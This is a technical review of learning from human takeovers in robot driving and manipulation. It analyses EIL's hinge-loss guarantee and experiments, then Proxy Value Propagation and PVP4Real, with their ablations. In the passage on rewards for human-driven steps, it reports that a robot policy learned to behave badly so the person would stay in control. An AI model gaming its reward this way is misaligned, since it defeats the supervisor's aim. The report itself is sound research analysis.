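Hinge losses usually include a margin. The lecture notes *Online Convex Optimization* (2013) give the standard form as max(0, 1 − t·y), where t is the score and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The score avoids a penalty only if it is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. EIL's hinges have no margin, so the weights (0, 0) had no loss in the wall example. With B = 0, an all-zero score has no loss on any other log either.

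The guarantee proves almost nothing, because the all-zero score always has zero loss, so ε_N is 0 no matter what the person did. An algorithm that returned this useless score in every round would have no regret and satisfy Theorem 1.

A small loss, like a zero loss, doesn't show that the policy is good. With B = 0, multiplying all the weights of a linear score by a positive constant multiplies the loss by the same constant, but doesn't change which action has the lowest score. In the wall example, the weights (−1, 0.5) steer the car towards walls and have a loss of 1.2. Dividing both weights by 1,000 reduces the loss to 0.0012 without changing how the car steers.

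Shalev-Shwartz requires a surrogate for a hard-to-minimise loss to be convex and never lower than the loss it replaces. EIL's hinge losses replace a count of violated constraints, but they can be lower than that count. A score of zero everywhere violates the constraint on every bad step and every correction, yet its hinge loss is 0. Ross and colleagues do require the surrogate to be no lower than the loss it replaces when they turn a bound on the training loss into a bound on the task cost.

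Adding a margin m inside each hinge would fix this. The penalties become:

- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s, a) − B + m)
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s, a) + m)
- for a correction, the sum over all alternatives a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) + m).

In the wall example with m = 0.1, the weights (0, 0) now have a loss of 0.1 each for the step left alone, the bad step and the correction, or 0.3 in total. The good weights (1, −0.5) still have zero loss because they satisfy each constraint with at least 0.3 to spare. Every violated constraint now adds at least 0.1 to the loss, so an average bounds loss of 0.02 means the scores are on the wrong side of the threshold for at most 20 per cent of the steps.

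That still does not bound the time outside G, because the bounds loss measures how correctly the robot's actions are scored, and the robot can still take an action scored as bad if all the alternatives score worse. A bound requires assuming that the robot's chosen action never scores above B. Every step with a bad label then incurs a loss of at least m, and if the labels are right, the share of time outside G is at most the bounds loss divided by m. The assumption fails when the robot reaches a state where every action scores as bad.

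A margin would also make the guarantee reflect a supervisor's inconsistency. Another referee of the 2020 paper imagined a person who, starting from the same state, sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. One correction then requires left to score lower than right, and another requires the reverse. Without a margin, equal scores bring both hinge losses to zero. Adding a margin m makes the two losses sum to at least 2m, whatever the scores are. This loss becomes part of ε_N, and further rounds of training can't remove it.

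Spencer and colleagues' car did learn to avoid collisions, so its training evidently didn't end at zero. It is unclear whether their code used a margin. Neither their 2020 paper nor the journal version mentions a margin or names any released code, and Spencer's web page lists the 2020 paper without any code.

### When the regret goes to zero

The two-step proof doesn't need convex losses, but it is useful only if the regret shrinks, and the results that Spencer and colleagues rely on for that do require them. In a footnote, they assume that Q is convex in its parameters. That makes the loss convex for good-enough steps, where the penalty rises with Q, but the penalty for a bad step falls as Q rises, so Q would need to be concave there.

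For all the penalties to be convex whichever labels the steps receive, Q has to be both convex and concave, which means linear in its parameters (apart from a constant). The model car's score meets this condition because it was a weighted sum of features, but a neural network doesn't. To see why a convex Q isn't enough, suppose Q = θ² − 1 for some bad step, with B = 0. At θ = −1 and θ = 1 the score is 0, so there is no penalty. Halfway between them, at θ = 0, the score is −1 and the penalty is 1. A convex function can't rise between two points where it is zero, so this penalty isn't convex even though Q is.

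Convexity alone is not enough for Follow-the-Leader. Spencer and colleagues state that its average regret shrinks roughly as 1/N when the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz derive regret bounds of this kind in *Mind the Duality Gap*. But a hinge loss on a linear score consists of flat pieces joined at corners, so it isn't strongly convex.

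Shalev-Shwartz gives an example of Follow-the-Leader failing on linear losses. In each round, the algorithm picks the leader, the parameter value with the lowest total loss so far. The parameter w can take any value from −1 to 1. The loss is −0.5w in the first round, and then alternates between w and −w. After the first round the leader is w = 1, which has a loss of 1 in the second round. That makes w = −1 the new leader, which has a loss of 1 in the third round. Follow-the-Leader has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while a constant w = 0 would have had no loss at all. If EIL's hinges had a margin, a supervisor who kept switching between accepting and rejecting the same action could make EIL's scores swing in a similar way.

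A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the squared weights to the loss, which makes it strongly convex. Ross and colleagues did this in their kart and Mario experiments. In EIL without a margin, the all-zero weights would be the only ones with zero loss, so Follow-the-Leader would return them after every round. EIL would therefore need both the margin and the extra term.

Online gradient descent is another option, though Spencer and colleagues mention it only as a way to avoid storing data. Shalev-Shwartz proves that, for convex losses, its average regret over N rounds is at most WL√(2/N), where L limits how steep the losses are and W limits the size of the weights it competes with. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. This guarantee gives online gradient descent better theoretical support than Follow-the-Leader for EIL's hinge losses.

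The theorem also assumes that each round reveals a policy's average loss over all the runs it might produce. On the model car, a round was a single run of at most 70 steps. Ross and colleagues' version for limited data adds a term to the bound:

ℓ_max · √(2 ln(1/δ) / (mN))

Here ℓ_max is the largest possible loss, m is now the number of runs per round, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Spencer and colleagues note that their proof extends in the same way. At 95 per cent confidence, with 24 rounds of one run each, as on the model car, the extra term is about half of ℓ_max. Reducing it to a twentieth of ℓ_max would take about 2,400 runs, so the theorem can't explain why the car learned to drive in 24.

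## The driving experiments: a simulator, a model car and a video game

A more likely reason the car learned quickly is that it had very little to learn. Spencer and colleagues gave it a map, a planner and a short list of predefined measurements, so EIL only had to learn how much weight to give each one.

### What was left to learn

The car is a MuSHR, an open-source robot one-tenth the size of a real car, with a laser scanner, a depth camera and a small onboard computer. It had to drive laps round a rectangular track without colliding. It had a rough reference path to follow, but such a path can turn too sharply or run through an obstacle, so the car also had to learn when to leave it.

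At each step the car chooses among 64 motion primitives, which are short manoeuvres planned in advance. Each primitive lasts 15 steps and covers about 3 metres. The controller predicts where each one would take the car and averages four features over the predicted positions:

- whether the car is outside the boundary (0 or 1)
- how sharply the path curves
- the distance to the nearest obstacle
- the distance to the reference path.

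The score Q is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. The car picks the primitive with the lowest score, carries out only its first step, and then scores all 64 again from its new position. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Changing the constant or the overall scale of the four weights doesn't change which primitive scores lowest, so training had to find only three independent numbers to determine the driving. The abstract describes this as learning collision avoidance "from scratch" with about one minute of expert control. The weights were learned from scratch, but the map, the planner and the features were not.

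The planning horizon also determined the length of the pre-takeover window. The controller plans 15 steps ahead, so if the car is heading for a wall, it first predicts the collision when the wall is 15 steps away. Spencer and colleagues therefore labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They argue that this horizon mattered more than the person's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. They set α_E to 0, so none of the person's own steps counted as bad, and λ to 1.

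With 64 primitives, the loss for each correction adds up 63 comparisons, so a correction can weigh far more than a good-enough step even when λ = 1, which nominally weights implicit and explicit feedback equally. Spencer and colleagues report that λ = 1 worked well and give no results for other values.

The person steered freely rather than choosing from the library, so the researchers had to translate the steering into primitives. They compared the path the person drove with the predicted path of each primitive and recorded the closest match. They measured closeness by the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

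They trained on two stretches of the track separately, a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Every method started from the same very bad weights and one complete example drive. In each round the car started from roughly the same place and drove 50 to 70 steps, or 10 to 15 metres. This kind of score is poorly suited to the turn, because a car that hits the wall by clipping the inside of the corner for one step out of 15 raises the averaged boundary feature by only 0.07.

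### A simulated supervisor with a known threshold

In the simulator, a program acted as the expert. It used the same four features as the car, with weights the researchers had tuned by hand, to score each of the car's actions. When a score rose above a threshold B_E, the program took over, and it handed control back once the score dropped below B_E again.

The researchers measured progress on a fixed set of states. For each state, they used the expert's weights to score the action the trained policy would choose and the action the expert would choose, then averaged the difference. By this measure EIL beat behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger in the hallway and in the turn, whether the researchers counted all the steps driven or only those the expert supplied. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same total amount of driving, and better for the same number of expert steps.

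Only the comparison with HG-DAgger isolates the implicit signal, because HG-DAgger is EIL without the bounds loss. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to the implicit labels. That seems right for this simulator, but it is also about the most favorable setting for EIL that one could build. The program defines good-enough actions as those whose weighted sum of four features is below a threshold, and EIL searches for a set of exactly that form using the same features. A human supervisor's idea of acceptable driving need not take that form.

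The simulator departs from EIL's assumptions in one respect, because the program has no reaction time and takes over straight after the first action above B_E. Up to 14 of the 15 steps in each window were therefore good enough by the program's own standard. EIL labelled them bad and still performed best. Many of these steps were probably close to the threshold, as the car was already heading for trouble, so this is only mild evidence that the window can be too long without doing harm.

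The researchers were surprised that the hallway took longer to learn than the turn, since driving straight ought to be easier. They suggest that most states in a hallway look alike, so it takes a while to come across the few that matter. On the real car, the turn took longer, because errors in the car's estimate of its own position made it hard to clear the corner.

### Too much and too little intervention

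A scripted expert can also be made stricter or more lenient, which is hard to do with a person. The researchers trained EIL with the expert's threshold, B_E, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared the policies after 200 steps, or three to four runs. At −1 the expert interrupts constantly, so it does more of the work, and the car makes few mistakes of its own and sees few of the states it would learn most from. If the threshold fell further, the expert would drive all the time, as in behaviour cloning. At 1 the expert hardly ever steps in, and the car gets neither corrections nor bad labels. The best results came from thresholds in between, and the researchers advise that "less is more" for anyone who can be patient.

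The sweep is less informative about lenient supervisors than it appears. EIL is meant to find a policy that its supervisor won't interrupt, but the simulation measures how close the policy comes to the expert's preferred actions. A car whose supervisor has B_E = 1 might never trigger another takeover and still score poorly on this measure. The B_E values also don't carry over to other robots, because they depend on the scale of the hand-tuned weights.

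### The real car

On the physical car, a human expert took over when the car was about to collide or steered too jerkily, and was told to apply both criteria as consistently as possible. The researchers counted how many steps each method needed before the car consistently drove the right turn without a collision. They also measured jerkiness, based on how fast the steering angle changes, and the average distance to obstacles. The table gives the results, with jerkiness and distance measured for each method's policy after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

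| | Expert steps until no collisions | Total steps until no collisions | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Behaviour cloning never learned the turn, even with more than five times as many expert steps as EIL needed. HG-DAgger and EIL, which both use takeovers, did learn it, and HG-DAgger learned it sooner. If every run lasted the full 70 steps, HG-DAgger needed 8 runs and EIL needed 16. EIL also needed 39 per cent more expert steps than HG-DAgger.

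This is the opposite of the result in the simulator. Spencer and colleagues still write that the car experiment corroborates their finding that EIL needs the fewest samples. On the car, EIL needed fewer samples than behaviour cloning but more than HG-DAgger, and they did not report a DAgger run. The journal version says HG-DAgger needed "slightly fewer samples", which understates the difference, since it needed half as many.

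On the real car, EIL's implicit labels made the steering smoother but did not make the car stop colliding any sooner. EIL's jerkiness was 38 per cent lower than HG-DAgger's and 18 per cent above the human's, whereas HG-DAgger's was 90 per cent above the human's. HG-DAgger's car wove from side to side through the turn. But EIL's car drove 4 centimetres closer to obstacles on average than HG-DAgger's, and both drove much closer to them than the human did.

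Smoothness by itself is a poor guide to good driving. The smoothest policy of all came from behaviour cloning, and that car was still hitting things. (The published formula for jerkiness adds up the changes over a whole run. If the unit is radians, a total of 0.0135 would be less than one degree of steering in a sharp turn, so the figures are probably averages per step. The comparison between methods isn't affected.)

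The researchers think the car weaves because HG-DAgger trains mostly on recoveries, which are jerky because the person is rescuing a car in trouble. EIL also learns from long stretches of ordinary steering in which the person did not intervene, and from the swerve before each takeover, which is labeled bad. They add that a positive α_E can teach the car to avoid the person's first, jerky moments in control. That may be true, but it can't explain these results if α_E was 0, the value they report using.

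A separate experiment supports their account of HG-DAgger. In *ReIL*, Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022) trained a small indoor robot with a camera to drive round obstacles. With HG-DAgger, the robot's path oscillated more and more as the supervisor's corrections accumulated. Their method, ReIL, combines imitation with reinforcement learning that penalises takeovers. With both methods trained on the same recorded data, the average change in turning speed per step was 0.158 for HG-DAgger and 0.056 for ReIL.

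They also tried a version without the reinforcement learning, which copied the human's actions and, with less weight, the robot's own. Its figure during live training was 0.081, compared with 0.07 for full ReIL and 0.14 for HG-DAgger. Most of the gain in smoothness may therefore come from keeping the robot's ordinary driving in the training data, and less from learning which parts of it were bad. The comparison is rough, because HG-DAgger had a round of behaviour cloning beforehand and this version did not, and the copying-only robot also got slower as training went on. Parnichkun and colleagues did not run EIL, and they warn that their versions of rival methods are not complete implementations.

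### The reviewers' objections

The published reviews of Spencer and colleagues' 2020 paper also criticise the experiments. The reviewers read the submitted manuscript, and the final version addresses some of their points.

One reviewer thought the comparison on the car might be unfair to HG-DAgger, which had used about 50 per cent fewer samples and 30 per cent fewer expert demonstrations than EIL. This concern is partly resolved by the caption of the published table, according to which the sample counts are results, measuring how long each method took to stop colliding, and jerkiness was compared after 24 rounds for both. But the caption doesn't give the number of expert steps each method had received by then, which matters because HG-DAgger learns only from those steps.

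Another reviewer asked why HG-DAgger needed less expert data than EIL to learn to avoid collisions, when EIL had clearly performed better in simulation. The reviewer suggested that smooth driving was a second, unstated goal. An expert rescuing the car from a wall isn't demonstrating smoothness, so HG-DAgger would learn only to avoid collisions, while EIL would have to satisfy both goals and take longer.

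This is probably the best available reading of the table. The final text makes the second goal explicit, since the expert took over for jerkiness as well as for impending collisions, but it doesn't discuss the consequence. People may take over because of preferences that their corrections never show, and EIL can learn these from the timing of the takeovers, but only if the score can express them. Here it could, because curvature was one of the four features. Repeating the experiment with an expert who took over only to prevent collisions would settle the matter, but neither version of the paper reports such a test. If the reviewer is right, EIL would lose much of its advantage in smoothness in that test and might catch up on the number of samples.

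The reviewers also complained about units. One reviewer could not tell whether a "query" was a single step or a whole drive, and found that samples, iterations and trajectories were undefined. The final text defines a trajectory as a sequence of at most T samples and gives the number of steps per iteration. The graphs still use "expert queries" as the unit, which apparently means steps the expert supplied. The same reviewer had noticed that the hallway took more queries than the turn, which the final text attributes to repetitive states.

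Spencer and colleagues ended the 2020 paper with a plan for a user study to test how far their claims hold when the expert is less consistent. The journal version has no user study, but it adds a third experiment with an artificial expert and describes the earlier car results more boldly. In 2020 they put those results under a heading that learning only from recoveries "can harm performance", whereas in the journal version they present the same numbers under the claim that implicit feedback gives a "clear performance boost over baseline".

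Both versions refer to the human expert in the singular, and the journal version adds that this person was trained to be very consistent. Neither reports how many times the researchers repeated the training on the car, and the table has no error bars, so each row may describe one training run with one person. If so, a difference between 8 and 16 runs could easily be chance, and so could 4 centimetres of clearance. The difference in jerkiness is better supported, if only because another group saw the same weakness in HG-DAgger on another robot. These results may not apply to untrained supervisors. Schwager and colleagues decided against interactive imitation learning for their cruise control because they did not expect ordinary drivers to intervene consistently enough.

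### A video game with an erratic expert

The journal version adds an experiment in CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above. Spencer and colleagues fixed the car's acceleration at a low value, removed the brake and left three steering positions. They shrank each frame to 8 by 8 pixels. The expert was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to score each action. Its scores determined both how the expert drove and when it took over.

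This expert often gave very different scores to frames that looked nearly the same, so it let some bad driving pass and interrupted some good driving. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving. The researchers conclude that an inconsistent or suboptimal expert limits what the robot can learn, and they take the result as a good indication of what might happen with a human novice.

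The design of the networks makes the paper's explanation for the ceiling doubtful, though the ceiling itself may be real. The expert converts each frame into 8 hidden values, then scores each of the three steering positions with a weighted sum of those values plus a constant, which takes 27 numbers in total. The robot used the same 8 hidden values but learned its own 27 numbers. One setting of those numbers would reproduce the expert's scores exactly (with the sign reversed, since EIL prefers low scores), and the robot would then agree with every correction the expert made.

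The corrections didn't contradict one another, however erratic the scores looked to someone comparing frames. HG-DAgger, which trains only on the corrections, reached the ceiling too. More plausibly, the takeovers covered too few situations to distinguish the right setting from all the others that fitted. This agrees with the researchers' remark that the final policy depended heavily on the starting weights. For EIL, the wrongly labelled steps in the window could have added to the problem.

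A trained DQN is also a strange stand-in for a novice, because it always gives the same score to the same frame, while a person may accept a manoeuvre on one lap and interrupt it on the next. Without a run of the same game under a more consistent expert, it is hard to tell how much of the performance ceiling was due to inconsistency.

### A re-test with late takeovers

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) compared EIL with HG-DAgger in three simulated traffic scenes, using human supervisors. They focused on late takeovers. The supervisors started strict and became more tolerant as the car improved, and sometimes they did not react in time. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

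| Scene and measure | EIL | HG-DAgger | Runs ended early, EIL | Runs ended early, HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance travelled | 129.7 | 509.5 | 100% | 85% |
| Roundabout, share of runs completed | 0.610 | 0.612 | 30% | 36% |
| Intersection, share of runs completed | 0.481 | 0.520 | 44% | 45% |

EIL and HG-DAgger performed similarly at the roundabout and the intersection. The largest gaps, in early endings at the roundabout and in completed runs at the intersection, were about one reported standard deviation. On the highway, EIL's car drove faster than HG-DAgger's but did not finish a single run. In another test, where a program supervised a simulated humanoid robot and took over late, EIL earned a reward of 2,433 and HG-DAgger earned 3,344.

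Zhu and colleagues attribute the highway result to late takeovers. EIL then labels some of the bad driving before the takeover "good enough", so the learned score rates risky driving too highly. Late takeovers also hurt copying, but less. On the humanoid, HG-DAgger's reward fell from 4,165 with prompt takeovers to 3,343 with late ones.

These results need some caution, because Zhu and colleagues were promoting their own method and had to adapt EIL to a different kind of controller. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling everything outside the window as good did not work well, and neither did labelling all 30 steps as bad, so they labelled steps as good only if they lay outside the 30-step window. Their own method, in which the supervisor also grades how late each takeover was, covered 927.7 units of highway, and 34 per cent of its runs ended early.

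Another of their results suggests that delay was only part of the problem. Their method normally adds random noise to the expert's actions and penalises the learned cost for differing from the size of the noise. When they removed this penalty and relied on the takeovers to shape the cost, their own car also became fast and reckless, and 99 per cent of its runs ended early, even though it still had the information about delays. In these scenes the policy could choose any combination of acceleration and steering, which gave it many chances to find an action that a badly fitted cost function rates as safe. The model car had only 64 manoeuvres to choose from and three numbers to learn, so this kind of error was much less likely.

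## Proxy Value Propagation: labels on the human's and the robot's actions

Late takeovers hurt EIL because the designer has to decide in advance how long before a takeover the bad driving began. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) uses the Bellman equation, which EIL gave up, to carry the effect of a takeover to earlier steps, so it needs no pre-takeover window. It does this without a reward. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which first appeared in 2023. Newer methods have since beaten its scores, but its ablations are still the best evidence on which parts of the method matter.

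### What PVP records and fits

The person takes over by pressing a button. During the takeover, the robot's policy keeps choosing actions, but only the person's actions reach the controls. For each step, the log stores the state s, the person's action a_h, the action a_n that the policy would have taken (n for "novice"), and the next state s′. These steps go into one buffer, and the steps the robot drove by itself go into another.

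PVP learns a score function Q in which, unlike in EIL, a high score is good. The first part of its loss applies to takeover steps:

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

It pushes the person's action towards +1 and the robot's rejected action towards −1. The second part applies to every step in both buffers:

(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

Here a is the action that reached the controls, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99 in the experiments. This is a temporal-difference (TD) loss, which trains Q to satisfy the Bellman equation without the reward term. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so the takeovers still influence training when they become rare.

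When the robot has only a few possible actions, it picks the one with the highest Q. Steering and throttle vary continuously, so a second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the highest Q. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) introduces PVP4Real, a version of PVP for real robots. PVP4Real uses the same two losses for Q, but also trains the actor to copy the person's actions during takeovers, as HG-DAgger does.

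PVP gives −1 labels to the actions the robot would have taken during the takeover, mostly in states the person had steered into, whereas EIL gives bad labels to actions the robot carried out before the takeover. In the driving tasks, the person couldn't see the actions that PVP labels −1. Labeling them this way therefore assumes that the robot would have been wrong throughout the takeover, which is doubtful if the person keeps control for a few seconds on an empty road. When the robot would have done the same as the person, that action gets both labels, and (Q − 1)² + (Q + 1)² is lowest at Q = 0. A good action they agree on therefore loses its high value but isn't marked as bad.

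### Fixed targets and thresholds

The two methods treat the skidding run quite differently:

| Part of the run | EIL | PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–50, left alone | Good side of the threshold | No label |
| Steps 51–60, the skid | Bad side of the threshold | No label |
| Steps 61–75, the person's actions | Better than every alternative (61–63 also bad) | +1 |
| Steps 61–75, the robot's rejected actions | Worse than the person's | −1 |
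| Steps 76–100, left alone | Good side of the threshold | No label |

Fixed targets remove one of EIL's problems. If EIL's hinge losses have no margin, a score of zero everywhere satisfies them, whereas in PVP it gives a loss of 2 at every takeover step. But fixed targets also treat every correction as equally good and every rejected action as equally bad. They penalise a score of 1.5 for an excellent recovery, whereas EIL doesn't penalise a score for being far on the right side of its threshold.

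Capping the scores seems to help in practice. PVP's label loss expands to Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)). The squared terms keep the last term from pushing the two scores apart without limit. When Peng and colleagues trained without the squared terms in CARLA, a driving simulator, the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27. They report that the uncapped scores reinforced extreme actions and made the person's and the robot's actions harder to tell apart.

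PVP also depends more on the person's ability to demonstrate the task. Unlike EIL, it can't learn from emergency stops alone, and Peng and colleagues list tasks that a person can't demonstrate as one of its limitations.

### How a label travels back

Reduce the skid to three steps. At s1 the car enters the bend too fast, at s2 it slides, and at s3 the person takes over. The labels give the person's action at s3 a value of 1 and the robot's rejected action −1. The earlier steps have no labels, so the TD loss sets their values. With a discount of 0.9, the result depends on which action at s3 the TD loss uses:

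| Action the robot carried out | TD uses the rejected action at s3 | TD uses the person's action at s3 |
|---|---|---|
| At s2 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| At s1 | 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

(The table ignores the TD loss at s3 itself, which pulls the person's action somewhat below 1.)

The published formula takes the maximum, which gives the right-hand column. For continuous actions, PVP builds on TD3, which normally replaces the maximum with the value of the actor's current choice. The left-hand column then applies until the actor learns the correction at s3, and the right-hand column applies afterwards. So the −1 label can propagate to earlier steps only until then. After that, PVP gives the slide a high value, because it led to a state where the robot now acts correctly.

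PVP's labels reach much further back than EIL's ten-step window, which missed the car's fast entry into the bend at step 45. With the actual discount of 0.99, a label at step 61 keeps 85 per cent of its size at step 45, so PVP gives the fast entry a value of about −0.85 at first, and about +0.85 once the car has learned to steer out of the skid.

This looks like a weakness, and Peng and colleagues do not discuss it. It shows up in the two-state example that Spencer and colleagues used against HG-DAgger, where going left at s0 leads to the unacceptable state s1 and going right avoids it. The person's correction at s1 gets a value of 1, so with a discount of 0.9, going left at s0 gets 0.9. If going right ends the run without a takeover, it gets 0. PVP then trains the robot to go left, into the state the person wanted it to avoid. If the person keeps taking over at s1 after the robot has learned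 the correction, the two labels start to cancel, which lowers the value of going left but never below that of going right.

Peng and colleagues found a stronger form of this incentive when they tried rewards instead of labels. They could give +1 for each step the person drove, but not −1 for a rejected action, because nobody knows which state it would have led to. The policy learned nothing useful. They attribute this to the robot being able to collect reward by behaving badly so that the person would always be in control. Rewards add up, so with a discount of 0.99 a permanent takeover would have a value of 100, whereas PVP's labels keep the value near 1, which makes the incentive much weaker but doesn't remove it.

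Ordinary demonstrations probably limit this problem, as they do for HG-DAgger. The supervisors in the 2023 study were advised to drive the first one or two runs themselves, and PVP labels all those actions +1. If a supervisor has driven through s0 and gone right, going right has a value of 1, which is higher than the 0.9 for going left.

### What a step left alone contributes

Peng and colleagues describe the steps where the person didn't intervene as "aligned with human preferences", but their loss doesn't use this. The TD term treats a step the same way whether the person was watching or driving. A step without intervention contributes a record of which state followed which action, and its value comes entirely from what happened next. If a run ends without any takeover, values of zero satisfy the TD loss at every step. PVP therefore doesn't label the steps of such a run as good, while EIL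 counts every one of them as good enough.

This helps when the supervisor is slow or distracted, because PVP doesn't mark the bad driving before a late takeover as acceptable. Peng and colleagues still assume an attentive person who demonstrates well. Their only theoretical bound concerns training, when the person can still step in. If the person misses a bad action with probability κ, acts badly with probability ε and is in control for a share ψ of the time, the discounted number of violations is at most (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.01, ε = 0.05, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, that is 2.85. The bound mostly shows that training is as safe as its supervisor, and it doesn't cover the policies that training produces, as EIL's theorem does.

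In the PVP4Real paper, Peng and colleagues criticise EIL for imitating the robot's own unreliable actions and for needing a carefully tuned setting to decide which ones to imitate. They are right about the tuning, but "imitating" overstates what EIL does. Imitation would keep pulling the policy towards the robot's action, whereas a step that already scores below the threshold adds nothing to EIL's loss.

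### What the ablations test

In the 2023 experiments, five students supervised the robot in several simulators. The table shows the results most relevant to copying. MetaDrive is a driving simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) copies both the person's corrections and the robot's uninterrupted driving, with extra weight on the corrections.

| Method | MetaDrive, human steps | MetaDrive, success | CARLA, human steps | CARLA, success |
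|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 0.045 | 6,800 | 0.47 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 0.465 | 5,700 | 0.60 |
| PVP without the TD loss | 13,500 | 0.220 | – | – |
| PVP without the steps left alone | – | – | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 0.857 | 6,600 | 0.73 |

Removing the TD loss cut PVP's success rate by about three quarters. Without that loss, nothing trains Q outside the takeover states, but the actor still maximises Q everywhere. The result therefore shows that PVP depends on propagation, but not how much propagation would add to a method that works without it.

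The CARLA result is more informative. There, PVP trained without the steps where the person did not intervene did worse than plain copying with HG-DAgger, even though it kept both labels and still applied the TD loss to the person's driving. So the labels on corrections were not enough to beat copying, and PVP also needed the data from the robot's own driving. But IWR uses that data too, and it reached 0.60 without labelling any action as bad. On these figures, PVP's advantage over the better copying method is 0.13 in CARLA and 0.39 in MetaDrive.

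Only the full PVP rows have error bars, so the other results apparently come from single runs. Peng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every method look better than it is, especially one whose performance varies a lot between checkpoints.

Neither paper removes only the −1 label. Deleting it would be a poor test, because a score of 1 for every action would then fit the person's labels perfectly and give a TD error of only 0.01 per step, but the robot would have no preference between any two actions. A better test would replace the rejected action with a random one. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) did this for its own method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected actions, and the success rate fell by about half. The robot's actual mistakes are therefore probably informative, but this result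 doesn't measure their value in PVP.

### Later comparisons

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Tianjin University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, extends PVP so that Q predicts a distribution of values instead of a single number. It reports MetaDrive success rates of 0.83 for this version, 0.81 for PVP, 0.70 for IWR and 0.30 for HG-DAgger. Both versions of PVP used about 15,000 human steps, against roughly 35,000 for the copying methods. The gap between PVP and IWR is much smaller than in the 2023 paper. However, the crash rate for PVP in testing, 0.898 ± 0.15 per run, is identical to the 2023 figure, so it is unclear how independent this replication is.

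Cai and colleagues compared PVP directly with EIL, giving each method the same total number of steps within a task:

| Task and supervisor | EIL | IWR | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, human | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| MetaDrive, program | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Wiping a table, program | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Fitting a nut on a peg, program | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

PVP beat both in every row, but the margin was wide only in driving. The programmed supervisor's takeover rule may explain part of EIL's poor result there. Every ten steps, the supervisor predicted the outcome of the robot's next action and, if it predicted a crash, took over before the robot could act. The steps before a takeover had therefore passed the safety check, but EIL would label some of them bad because they fell within its window. The robot never carried out the dangerous action, so EIL could not label it, while PVP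 recorded it as the rejected action. EIL would be better suited to a supervisor who waits until trouble is visible before taking over.

In the PVP4Real paper, Peng and colleagues ran another comparison in simulation, with eight repetitions per method, and reported the results as curves. PVP4Real completed more of the driving tasks than EIL with less help from the expert, and it needed less help than PVP. PVP and PVP4Real differ mainly in the copying loss, so this is some evidence that copying improves on the value labels alone. But the programmed expert took over whenever it would have chosen the robot's action with a probability below 5 per cent. A robot that drove safely but differently from the expert could therefore still trigger takeovers, which probably favours copying.

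### PVP4Real on two robots

For the real-world tests, Peng and colleagues trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The delivery robot had to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting obstacles or people, using only colour and depth images. Both robots also had to follow a person from about 4 metres away, using the person's position and size in the camera image. A robot failed if it lost the person, came within 1 metre or fell more than 5 metres behind.

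Training started from scratch and took 2,000 steps per task, or about 7 minutes of supervision at five steps per second. Each session finished within 15 minutes. The only baseline was behaviour cloning, trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

| Robot and test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, empty corridor | 0.25 | 1.00 |
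| Delivery robot, fixed obstacles | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Delivery robot, person walking nearby | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Delivery robot, person suddenly appears | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Delivery robot, following straight ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delivery robot, following to the left | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Delivery robot, following to the right | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Delivery robot, followed person stops | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Go2, following straight ahead | 0.80 | 1.00 |
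| Go2, following to the left | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Go2, following to the right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Go2, following a sharp turn | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Go2, followed person stops | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The sharp turn did not occur in training. The cloned policy lost sight of the person and could not recover, because its demonstrations rarely showed the person leaving the camera's view. In the corridor, it often got stuck facing a wall.

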